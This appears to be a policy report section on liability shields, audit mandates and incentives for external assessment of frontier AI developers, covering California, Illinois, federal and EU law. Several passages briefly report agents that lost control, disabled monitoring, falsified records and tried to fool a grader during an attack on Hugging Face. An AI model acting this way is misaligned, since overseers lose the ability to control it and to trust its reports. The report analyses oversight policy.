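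## Legal protection in exchange for taking part

Legal protection reduces the risk a developer takes on through external assessment. This may matter more than commercial rewards to a company whose test records could end up in court.

| Protection | How it works | Cost it reduces | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Victims can't win damages for certain kinds of harm | Damages and most legal fees | Delay, staff time, bad publicity |
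| Presumption of reasonable care | A court assumes the developer was careful unless someone shows otherwise | The chance of losing a negligence case | Claims that don't depend on care, such as deception |
| Confidentiality | The law limits who may see shared information or use it in court | Leaks, bad publicity and self-incrimination | Damages, if victims can prove the facts another way |
| Exemption from competition law | Rivals may exchange safety findings or agree to wait for tests | Antitrust risk and the cost of waiting alone | Every other legal risk |
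| Protection for outside researchers | The developer promises not to sue or ban people who test in good faith | The researcher's risk, not the developer's | The developer's own liability |

### What a developer can be sued for now

California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI relies on state laws against unfair or fraudulent business practices and against public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, plus restitution and any profits from the violations. It also wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices.

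A company can't easily plan for these fines because their size depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted only the 80 or so incidents in which OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents, the fines would total about $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion.

Some of the evidence in California's suit against OpenAI comes from the company's own publications. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the Attorney General cites an October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

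The suit doesn't simply punish openness, since the state also objects that OpenAI made public only 27 of the 80 or so incidents. If OpenAI had published all of them, the state would have had a weaker case for deception, though perhaps a stronger one for nuisance.

Florida sued OpenAI in June. The lawsuit's ten counts include four for deceptive or unfair practices, two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's office alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings.

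A presumption of reasonable care would mainly help with Florida's two negligence counts. It would do little against California's suit, in which the state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and creating a nuisance.

### How SB 813 lost its shield

The best-known attempt to trade legal protection for outside review is California's SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney. Fathom, the group that promotes private verifiers, sponsored it and hoped to become one. In the original version of March 2025, a developer would have earned protection in four steps:

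1. A private organisation sends the state Attorney General a plan for checking AI models.
2. The Attorney General assesses its staff, methods and independence, and can approve it for three years.
3. The organisation audits a developer's model and certifies that the developer has taken "heightened care".
4. If the certified model later injures someone, the developer can use the certificate as a defence, unless its misconduct was intentional.

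The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) calls this protection "near total immunity". It would also have covered businesses that used the model. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family can't sue the company or the developer. The Attorney General could withdraw the certifier's approval, but that wouldn't compensate the family.

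McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. An injured person could rebut this presumption with contrary evidence (California Senate Committee on Appropriations, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). The presumption was a much smaller reward than immunity, because people who sue for negligence normally already have to prove carelessness.

The bill stalled that year. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman told Axios (2025) that the next version would offer a different kind of legal protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that later text instead dropped the presumption when a planned state commission replaced the Attorney General as the body that would approve verifiers.

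Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version of California's SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish the criteria for "independent verification organizations", so there may be no approved verifiers until then. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit's use of a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

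Developers gain very little from this. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company followed meaningful safety standards. The law also refers only to whether an audit was performed, not whether the developer passed it. A developer could cite the audit as evidence of care, but a victim could cite it as evidence that the company knew about a fault.

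### Other bills

| Bill | Who approves verifiers | What the developer must do | Who gets what protection | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | A state agency | Choose to have an audit | The developer may cite the audit in court | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 |
| Ohio HB 628 | The Attorney General | Have its model verified | The developer gets a rebuttable presumption against liability | Not enacted as of August 2026 |
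| Illinois SB 3444 | Nobody | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report | The developer is immune for the largest harms, unless it acted intentionally or recklessly | Not enacted as of August 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Department | Hire a verifier, if it is very large | The verifier is immune | Introduced in July 2026 |

The Ohio Legislature's analysis of HB 628 describes a presumption close to the one removed from SB 813. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would also license verifiers. The Virginia General Assembly (2026) has only ordered a study of whether to set up such a system. Virginia's is the only state bill on verifiers listed as enacted in the August tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026), which predates the signing of SB 813.

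Illinois SB 3444 would have given developers much broader legal protection while requiring much less of them. Fortune (2026) reports that it would have shielded them from liability when a model caused death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, a developer only had to publish two documents before release and avoid causing the harm intentionally or recklessly, according to PPC Land. The bill did not require outside review of those documents. Because the shield covered only the largest harms, a careless developer could have been liable for an accident that killed 50 people but not for one that killed 500. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

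The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to undergo outside assessment, so it has less need to reward them for taking part. Instead, it would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by a verifier's wilful misconduct. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

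Legal protection for verifiers could ease the shortage of evaluators, since few would accept work in which one missed danger might bankrupt them. But it also removes a reason to be careful. The bill partly makes up for this by letting the government revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out not to be safe enough. The verifier can keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This is close to the payment rule that Bova, Di Stefano and Han recommend, under which auditors lose money only for faults they should have caught.

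### Would a shield lead to more testing?

Supporters of a liability shield argue that companies avoid testing because they fear lawsuits, that a shield would remove this fear, and that the extra testing would be worth the compensation victims would lose. The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, liked the original SB 813 because it encouraged cooperation without heavy-handed regulation.

Developers' fear of lawsuits is plausible, because a large enough legal cost can make testing unprofitable. But it hasn't kept the leading developers from giving outsiders access. OpenAI signed its agreements with four embedded assessors in the same month that California sued it, without any legal protection for doing so. Fear of lawsuits may still have affected the terms, such as the rule against publishing employees' unconfirmed statements.

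Environmental law provides better evidence. Starting in 1993, roughly half of US states passed laws to protect companies that audited their own compliance with pollution rules. Some laws made the audit report privileged, which kept it out of court. Others waived penalties for violations that a company found, reported and fixed, and many states did both.

A 1998 evaluation by the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that these laws led companies to audit more. Protection seems to have had more effect on whether companies admitted what they found. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied facilities that reported their own violations to the EPA in return for lower penalties. Facilities were more likely to report if they had immunity, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them.

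Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies admitted were mostly small, and many were failures to file paperwork.

These findings give little support to the first premise and only partial support to the second. Immunity does seem to encourage disclosure, especially when the company also thinks a regulator might find the problem. AI could differ because a company that invites outsiders to assess it may be unable to keep the results private, as it could with a self-audit. Fear of lawsuits could therefore discourage external assessment more than it discouraged environmental self-audits.

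The industry's reaction to SB 813 should also discourage supporters of a shield. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed even the version with near-total immunity, objecting that the criteria were vague and that industry was excluded from the certifying bodies. In 2026 the Chamber worried that voluntary standards could become "de facto regulatory benchmarks", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A company that turned down certification might then look careless in court. The signed law addresses part of this worry, because failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself.

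### What victims would lose

Suppose an audit reduces a developer's yearly chance of causing a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%, and victims would normally win full compensation. The audit prevents $5 million of expected harm a year. If the developer gets immunity in return, victims of the remaining accidents lose $5 million a year in expected compensation.

Giving a developer immunity in exchange for an audit might be reasonable if the developer would otherwise have refused the audit. But the law would also give immunity to developers that already had audits. If one developer agrees to an audit because of the law and four others would have had audits anyway, the law prevents only $5 million of harm a year, while victims of all five lose $25 million in compensation.

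The prospect of paying compensation gives developers a reason to be careful, so removing it can make society poorer, even though compensation itself only moves money from one party to another. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned that certified developers would have little economic reason to look for new risks, and that businesses using their models would have a reason not to look at all. If developers became careless enough for the chance of an accident to return to 2%, the audit would have achieved nothing and victims would be much worse off.

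The third premise therefore seems weak as support for full immunity, at least for the leading developers, which already accept some outside assessment. Lawmakers could avoid most of the trade-off by protecting only the information that developers share and leaving victims' rights unchanged.

### Reporting incidents without confessing

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Only officials who need the information could see the reports, and the department would send anonymous totals to Congress and the President once a year.

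State Attorneys General could choose to receive the reports too, and nothing in the reporting section stops them from using a report in a lawsuit. OpenAI would have had to report an incident like the Hugging Face attack to a system that California's Attorney General could join. Aviation reporting works partly because the FAA promises not to use pilots' reports against them. If prosecutors can see the reports, developers will still file the ones the law requires, but they will probably have their lawyers write them and volunteer very little about near misses.

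Under the May 2025 version of SB 813, developers would have reported incidents to their private certifier, which would have given the state combined results. The certifier's role would have resembled NASA's in aviation, except that developers would also have depended on the certifier for their legal protection.

A good compromise would keep the risk assessment report out of court but let victims and prosecutors prove the same facts in other ways. US law does something similar for plane crashes. Victims can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report in a suit for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators collected.

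This compromise would need an extra safeguard for AI. A regulator can measure a factory's smoke without reading the company's audit, but only the developer has the logs of an internal model. If the law also kept the logs out of court, victims might have no other way to prove what happened. The protection should therefore cover the developer's analysis and admissions, but not the original records.

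### Letting competitors cooperate

Developers may also avoid cooperating because they fear breaking antitrust law. The May 2025 version of SB 813 called for certifiers to plan how they would reduce antitrust risk when sharing information, but it did not exempt anyone. A state can't simply release companies from federal antitrust law, so a dependable exemption would have to come from Congress.

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a possible model. It lets competitors exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, but doesn't permit them to fix prices or divide up markets. A similar exemption for AI could let one developer warn the others about a way around safety filters. The exemption would remove a legal risk but wouldn't give developers a reason to share, and the Act's information-sharing programme had the same weakness.

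An agreement among developers to delay releases until outsiders have finished testing is harder to justify. It would remove the disadvantage of waiting alone, which is one of the main deterrents to taking part. But large developers could also use it to keep out a faster rival, or to delay products for reasons unrelated to safety. An exemption for such agreements would be safer if a public body set the waiting period and ended it when the tests were complete.

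### Researchers who test without an invitation

Outside researchers who test public models need protection from the developers. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, they may have to ask it thousands of questions that look like misuse, and the company can respond by closing their accounts or threatening to sue.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. In return, researchers would follow rules such as reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it. This arrangement would be better for the public than a liability shield because the developer would get free testing and early warning of flaws, while victims would keep all their rights.

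Governments can provide only some of this protection. In 2024 the US Copyright Office considered exempting AI safety researchers from a law against breaking digital locks. It declined, partly because the researchers' difficulties came mainly from AI companies' control of their own platforms.

In 2026, evaluators chosen by developers get the strongest protections. Anthropic, for example, lets its top two tiers of evaluators publish without approval. Companies' policies on ordinary security flaws commonly promise not to sue people who follow the rules, but that promise is little help to a researcher who loses an account while studying a model's harmful answers.

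The main objection is that criminals could pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting trusted institutions such as universities vouch for people in advance. This would exclude some capable amateurs, so developers would also need to let banned users appeal.

The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report incidents confidentially. The Commerce Department would have to review every report from a developer, but could choose whether to review those from the public. A researcher might therefore take the risk of testing a model and get no response.

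### Buying a shallow review

Suppose two licensed verifiers can give a developer the same legal protection. One spends six months on its review and charges $1 million, while the other spends three weeks testing the public product and charges $300,000. A developer that mainly wants the protection will choose the cheaper review. The Senate Judiciary Committee feared that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients.

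Four conditions would make a shallow review much less useful to the developer:

- The protection covers only the models and risks that the verifier examined. Testing a public chatbot for three weeks would not protect the developer if an internal agent attacked another company.
- Courts can see the full report and the terms of access, so a victim can show how little the verifier checked.
- The developer loses protection if it withheld important evidence or ignored a fault.
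- Someone other than the developer chooses the verifier, and a second team repeats part of the work.

SB 813 as signed meets few of these conditions. It bars verifiers from accepting payment that depends on their findings and requires them to be operationally independent of the developer, but the developer can still choose and pay its verifier. A shallow review does limited damage under this law only because the developer gains so little from it.

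The FRONTIER Act has stronger safeguards. Verifiers must describe any important limits on their access and send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The government can also order another assessment to check their findings. These rules would make a shallow review easier to spot, and a state that offered developers legal protection could adopt them.

Stricter conditions also make the shield less attractive. If a developer expects a 1% chance each year of paying $50 million in damages, full immunity is worth $500,000 a year to it. That would pay for the three-week review but not the six-month one. A shield limited to what the verifier examined would be worth less.

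## Mandates and the threat of mandates

A developer that finds the rewards too small can decline to take part unless a law requires it. The European Union and three US states now have laws on the risks of the most advanced models, but only the Illinois law requires developers to hire an outside auditor. Where a law is only a possibility, developers may take part voluntarily in the hope of preventing it.

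### Four separate duties

People who argue about mandatory assessment often mix up four duties that a law can impose on a developer:

- to test its models
- to let outsiders test them
- to disclose the results
- to act on the results

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model can break into hospital networks. If the law requires only testing, the company can keep the result to itself. If the company must also publish the result, hospitals can prepare, but the model stays on sale. The company has to fix or withdraw the model only if the law requires that too. Unless outsiders are also allowed to test the model, everyone has to trust that the company tested it properly.

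California's SB 53 requires a large developer that releases a new model to describe any third-party evaluations, according to Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*. The law does not require developers to let outsiders test their models, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply.

| Law or bill | Main duties | Trigger | Fine | Status in December 2026 |
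|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test; reduce serious risks; let the Commission test on request | An especially capable model on the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Let outside evaluators test, with two exceptions | The developer signs | None of its own | In use |
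| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; disclose risk assessments | The developer has trained a very large model and earns over $500 million a year | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit of compliance | Much the same | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027; audits start in 2028 |
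| Great American AI Act | Hire a licensed auditor twice a year; respond to the findings | Much the same | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Discussion draft |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Let the US Energy Department evaluate a model before release | The developer wants to release an advanced model | At least $1 million per day | Not enacted |

Fines vary widely by jurisdiction. For a company that earns $500 million a year, a $1 million fine for a first violation in Illinois is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is at least 3%. A moderate audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer in Illinois might pay less for its first violation than for the audit it skipped. It would also have to explain to customers and reporters why it broke the law, which may deter it more than the fine.

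### Europe: outside evaluators by agreement, the Commission by right

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. These risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Act doesn't require developers to hire outside evaluators, but the code of practice does for companies that sign its chapter on safety and security.

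A signatory must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each major risk, with two exceptions. The first applies if the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as an earlier model that the company has good grounds to consider acceptable. The second applies if the company searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found no one qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

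Both exceptions are sensible, because a company shouldn't need a new outside study for every small update and can't hire evaluators when none are available. But the developer first decides whether each one applies. It could also write a call that no good evaluator would answer, by offering a week of access to a filtered model and insisting on a veto over publication. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, would have to check the terms of the call as well as the number of replies.

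The Commission's list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign. It must still comply with the AI Act and show in some other way that it does, and the Commission has warned non-signatories to expect more requests for information. By refusing, Meta therefore takes on some extra paperwork and loses some goodwill, but it keeps its access to the European market.

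The Commission also has powers that don't depend on anyone's signature. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office first asks a developer for information and can fine it for incomplete or misleading answers. If the information isn't enough, or if a scientific panel warns of a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model through technical interfaces or source code. A draft of the detailed rules also listed access to model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*.

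After that, the Commission can order the developer to correct a problem. It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU is therefore the only jurisdiction in the table whose law covers all four duties in some form, although developers have to disclose mainly to the authorities.

So far the public has seen mostly the first step, requests for information. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026. The office's powers took effect within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, and Brando Benifei of the European Parliament complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business press, that Benifei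 called on the office to use its powers more actively.

That attack also shows a limit of the Act. Most of the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was an unreleased prototype. The Commission could have asked about GPT-5.6 Sol, which was public, but its right to inspect the prototype would have been open to dispute.

### California, New York and Illinois

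In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) describes SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, as a pared-back successor. The law requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

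New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement in all three states nearly identical, apart from Illinois's audit requirement. As of July 2026, Illinois had the only AI law in the United States that required a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). In September, California added SB 813, which lets developers choose whether to hire a verifier, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of auditors by 2029 but doesn't require anyone to use them.

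The Illinois House passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, as MeriTalk SLG reports, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 7, 2026. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor each year. The act entitles the auditor to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking.

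The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Goodfire, for example, couldn't audit Anthropic because Anthropic has invested in it. Accenture might also struggle to qualify because of its joint business with Anthropic.

The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, but the auditor doesn't have to test any models. Suppose a company's framework promises to test how much every model can help with biological weapons and to hold back any model that scores above 60. The auditor must check whether the company ran the tests and respected the limit, but not whether 60 is a sensible limit. A company that promises only to "consider" its test results would pass the audit easily.

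The law still gives these promises some force. A developer that released a model with a score of 70 would break its own framework, and the Attorney General could seek a fine. This is the closest Illinois comes to requiring developers to act on results. Its weakness is that companies with ambitious frameworks take on more legal risk than companies with vague ones. In California, for example, a watchdog used OpenAI's own framework against it.

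The company must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It can remove trade secrets and anything whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify each removal. The law entitles state officials only to the redacted copy, so if a company deleted an embarrassing passage by calling it a trade secret, the auditor would know, but the Attorney General might have no easy way to find out.

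Developers must also report some incidents to Illinois within 72 hours, but whether the definition covers a case like the Hugging Face attack would be open to dispute. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack injured nobody. Deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring also counts, but only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents falsified records and tried to fool a grader, but OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that this happened inside a test and didn't make a catastrophe more likely. A law meant to reveal near misses should clearly cover an attack by hundreds of agents.

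### Proposals in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal comes from a Republican and a Democrat in the House. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, propose a system that would work as follows:

1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation licenses private verifiers.
2. Within a year of the law's enactment, and every six months after that, each large developer has a verifier audit it. The verifier gets access to records, staff and systems.
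3. The verifier judges whether the company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough.
4. It reports to the Center and describes any limits on what it could see.
5. The company has 30 days to send the Center its response, with the verifier's signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
6. Up to 14 days later, the company tells the verifier what it has done, if anything.

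This goes well beyond Illinois's approach, because a company with a useless framework would fail the third step. But the standard is very hard to apply. A framework is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can yet calculate either with much confidence, so two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The draft would require companies to respond to audit findings, but to fix the problems only in cases that later regulations specify. It would also make less information public than the Illinois law does. Audit reports would go to the government, and people couldn't obtain them through freedom of information requests. The public could read a company's framework and risk summaries, but not the auditor's opinion of them.

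These provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The first audit would come after 12 months, so developers would go through about four before the provisions expired. Until then, states couldn't regulate the development of AI models, and this restriction could override at least part of the Illinois law. A developer might accept two federal audits a year in exchange for not following many different state laws. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, also relies on licensed verifiers.

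Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter approach in 2025. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would evaluate advanced models, and a developer that refused to take part couldn't release its model. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two senators were pressing for a vote on an AI bill.

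Senators made little progress on AI safety legislation in September 2026. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that they might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. At the end of the month, a Republican objection blocked a safety-review bill from Senator Mark Warner, who promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The objection only prevented the Senate from passing the bill quickly by unanimous consent, so it could still return for a vote.

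### Volunteering to avoid a law

A bill that never passes may still influence companies. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a firm that bargains with a regulator under the threat of legislation.

Suppose a mandate would cost a developer $50 million and has a 20% chance of passing. The developer's expected loss is $10 million, so it gains by volunteering at any cost below that, provided this stops the mandate. If the chance is only 5%, the limit falls to $2.5 million. In general, a firm volunteers if the cost is less than *pM*, where *p* is the chance of a mandate and *M* is its cost to the firm.

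The regulator also has a minimum it should accept. If a law would prevent $100 million of harm and has a 20% chance of passing, it prevents $20 million of harm on average, so a regulator that cares only about preventing harm should accept any voluntary deal that prevents more. Companies can often reduce a risk more cheaply when they choose the method. Suppose each dollar the developer spends voluntarily prevents $2.50 of harm, compared with $2 under the law. The regulator then needs the developer to spend at least $8 million, and the developer will spend up to $10 million. Both sides gain from any amount in between, and the better negotiator gets more of the benefit.

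This deal prevents $20 million to $25 million of harm, while the law would have prevented $100 million. Both sides can therefore be right to sign an agreement that protects the public much less than a law would. Segerson and Miceli concluded that voluntary agreements can be good or bad for the environment, depending on how strong the threat is and who has more bargaining power.

In the example, one developer's decision settles whether the law passes. If five developers contributed equally to removing the 20% chance of passage, each would lower it by only four percentage points, so participating would be worth $2 million to each developer instead of $10 million. A developer that stayed out while the other four volunteered would still gain $8 million. This is why EPA's threat to regulate individual chemicals worked much better than its vague threat to regulate nanomaterials.

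### How credible is the threat?

By this reasoning, the prospect of a federal law should have motivated developers only weakly in the autumn of 2026. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president opposed to regulation. Six companies signed the White House Accord on the same day that Everett and Gold reported the stalled talks. The accord is a promise without penalties, which is about what the theory predicts when the threat of a law is weak. But the companies also had to answer for incidents and had reason to please the president, so the timing doesn't show why they signed.

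The threat of mandates has been more credible from the states, because they have passed laws. But a developer can't avoid these mandates by volunteering for external assessment. The Illinois audit requirement applies to every large developer, regardless of how many evaluators it has already invited.

The theory also assumes that companies would rather not have a law, but OpenAI called on Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). MultiState notes that OpenAI has also endorsed the three states' shared framework as the basis for a national standard. A developer that already pays for outside assessment loses little from a mandate and gains if its rivals have to pay too. It may also prefer one moderate law to several strict ones. Support for mandates in general is therefore weak evidence of what a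 company would accept. Support for a particular bill that would make the company do something new is stronger evidence.

### Who keeps a promise to regulate itself

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when a promise to self-police led to better compliance among companies that had reported their own violations to the EPA. They compared facilities that had made this commitment with others, using data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act.

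Facilities were more likely to keep their promise if regulators were watching them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to keep their promise.

The second result weakens the case for relying on threats. Segerson and Miceli explain why a firm signs, but a firm that signs only to escape a threat has little reason to do more than the minimum afterwards. Steady inspection seems to matter more for what a firm does after signing. The study doesn't fully establish causation, because facilities chose whether to make the promise, and those that acted without a threat may have been more conscientious to begin with.

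If the results carry over to AI, they don't support replacing law with promises. Regulators could monitor those facilities because the Clean Air Act gave them the right to enter. No such inspectors oversee the American AI developers that made promises under the accord, and the developers with the worst records would be the least likely to keep those promises.

### What a mandate can do that a promise can't

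A mandate binds developers that would otherwise refuse. It also removes much of the free-riding problem and the disadvantage of being the only developer to wait. Evaluators benefit too, because a developer that must admit an auditor has less power to punish a particular auditor by not inviting it back. In Illinois, however, the developer can still hire a different firm the next year.

One company told NTIA in its 2023 consultation that firms have few incentives to pay for external audits unless a law or a customer demands them. NTIA concluded that requirements, where warranted, would curb false claims and encourage better evaluation methods.

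The Illinois audit requirement covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. A company with little revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., could train an extremely powerful model without having to be audited. The revenue threshold spares small businesses a large expense, but training such a model already costs a great deal of money. Lawmakers could instead base the threshold on spending on computing power, which would cover a rich company without customers.

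### Objections to mandates

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's new auditing laws because national and international standards were still developing. Its concern is reasonable, since a bad test written into law may still be required after it stops being useful. A company might spend its money on passing that test and neglect a new danger. But lawmakers can require an audit without fixing its methods. The federal draft has verifiers propose their own methods and lose their licences if those methods become obsolete. Illinois officials must recommend updates to their law every year from 2029. Waiting can also delay rules for years, as when EPA took nearly nine years to go from its voluntary nanomaterials programme to a reporting rule.

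The shortage of evaluators is more serious. The EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If every developer suddenly needed an audit, the few experts might leave deeper voluntary projects to do routine audits.

But there are few developers to audit. METR's study of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks. Assessing ten developers twice a year on that scale would take about 12 full-time staff. Auditing a whole company might take ten times as much work, which would still require only about 120 people. Illinois left almost 18 months between signing its law and the first compulsory audits, so audit firms have time to train staff and know there will be paid work, which they couldn't be sure of under a voluntary system.

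Another worry is that audits will become box-ticking exercises. One commenter warned NTIA against bureaucratic checklists, and the outside certifiers in Responsible Care made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents. The Illinois law is open to this criticism because its auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own document. A developer could replace a demanding voluntary evaluator with a cheap compliance auditor and present the change as an improvement.

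It is best to keep the legal minimum separate from deeper assessment. A compliance audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it described, which outsiders often can't tell today. The law could then count a thorough assessment by a team like METR's towards the requirement, so that a developer wouldn't have to pay twice. Random rechecks by a second team, as in Gujarat, would make it riskier for an auditor to copy last year's report. Even with these measures, mandates suit audits of known risks better than they suit risk scanning.

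Critics also point to developers abroad and to open models, which anyone can download and modify. If only American companies have to wait for approval, a foreign rival may overtake them. This is a strong argument against a long mandatory delay before release, but a much weaker one against the Illinois law or the Great American AI Act, because neither makes a developer wait for an audit before releasing a model. The EU's rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe.

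Open models are harder to control after release. The AI Act exempts many open models from some of its duties, but not the most capable ones. If a foreign developer with no business in Europe puts a dangerous model online, the Commission can fine the developer, but a fine won't remove the copies people have already saved. Outsiders can test such a model freely without permission. However, they can't see how the developer trained it or test it before release, when a warning would do the most good. A mandate in the developer's home country could require the developer to allow both, but Europe and the United States can't impose one there.
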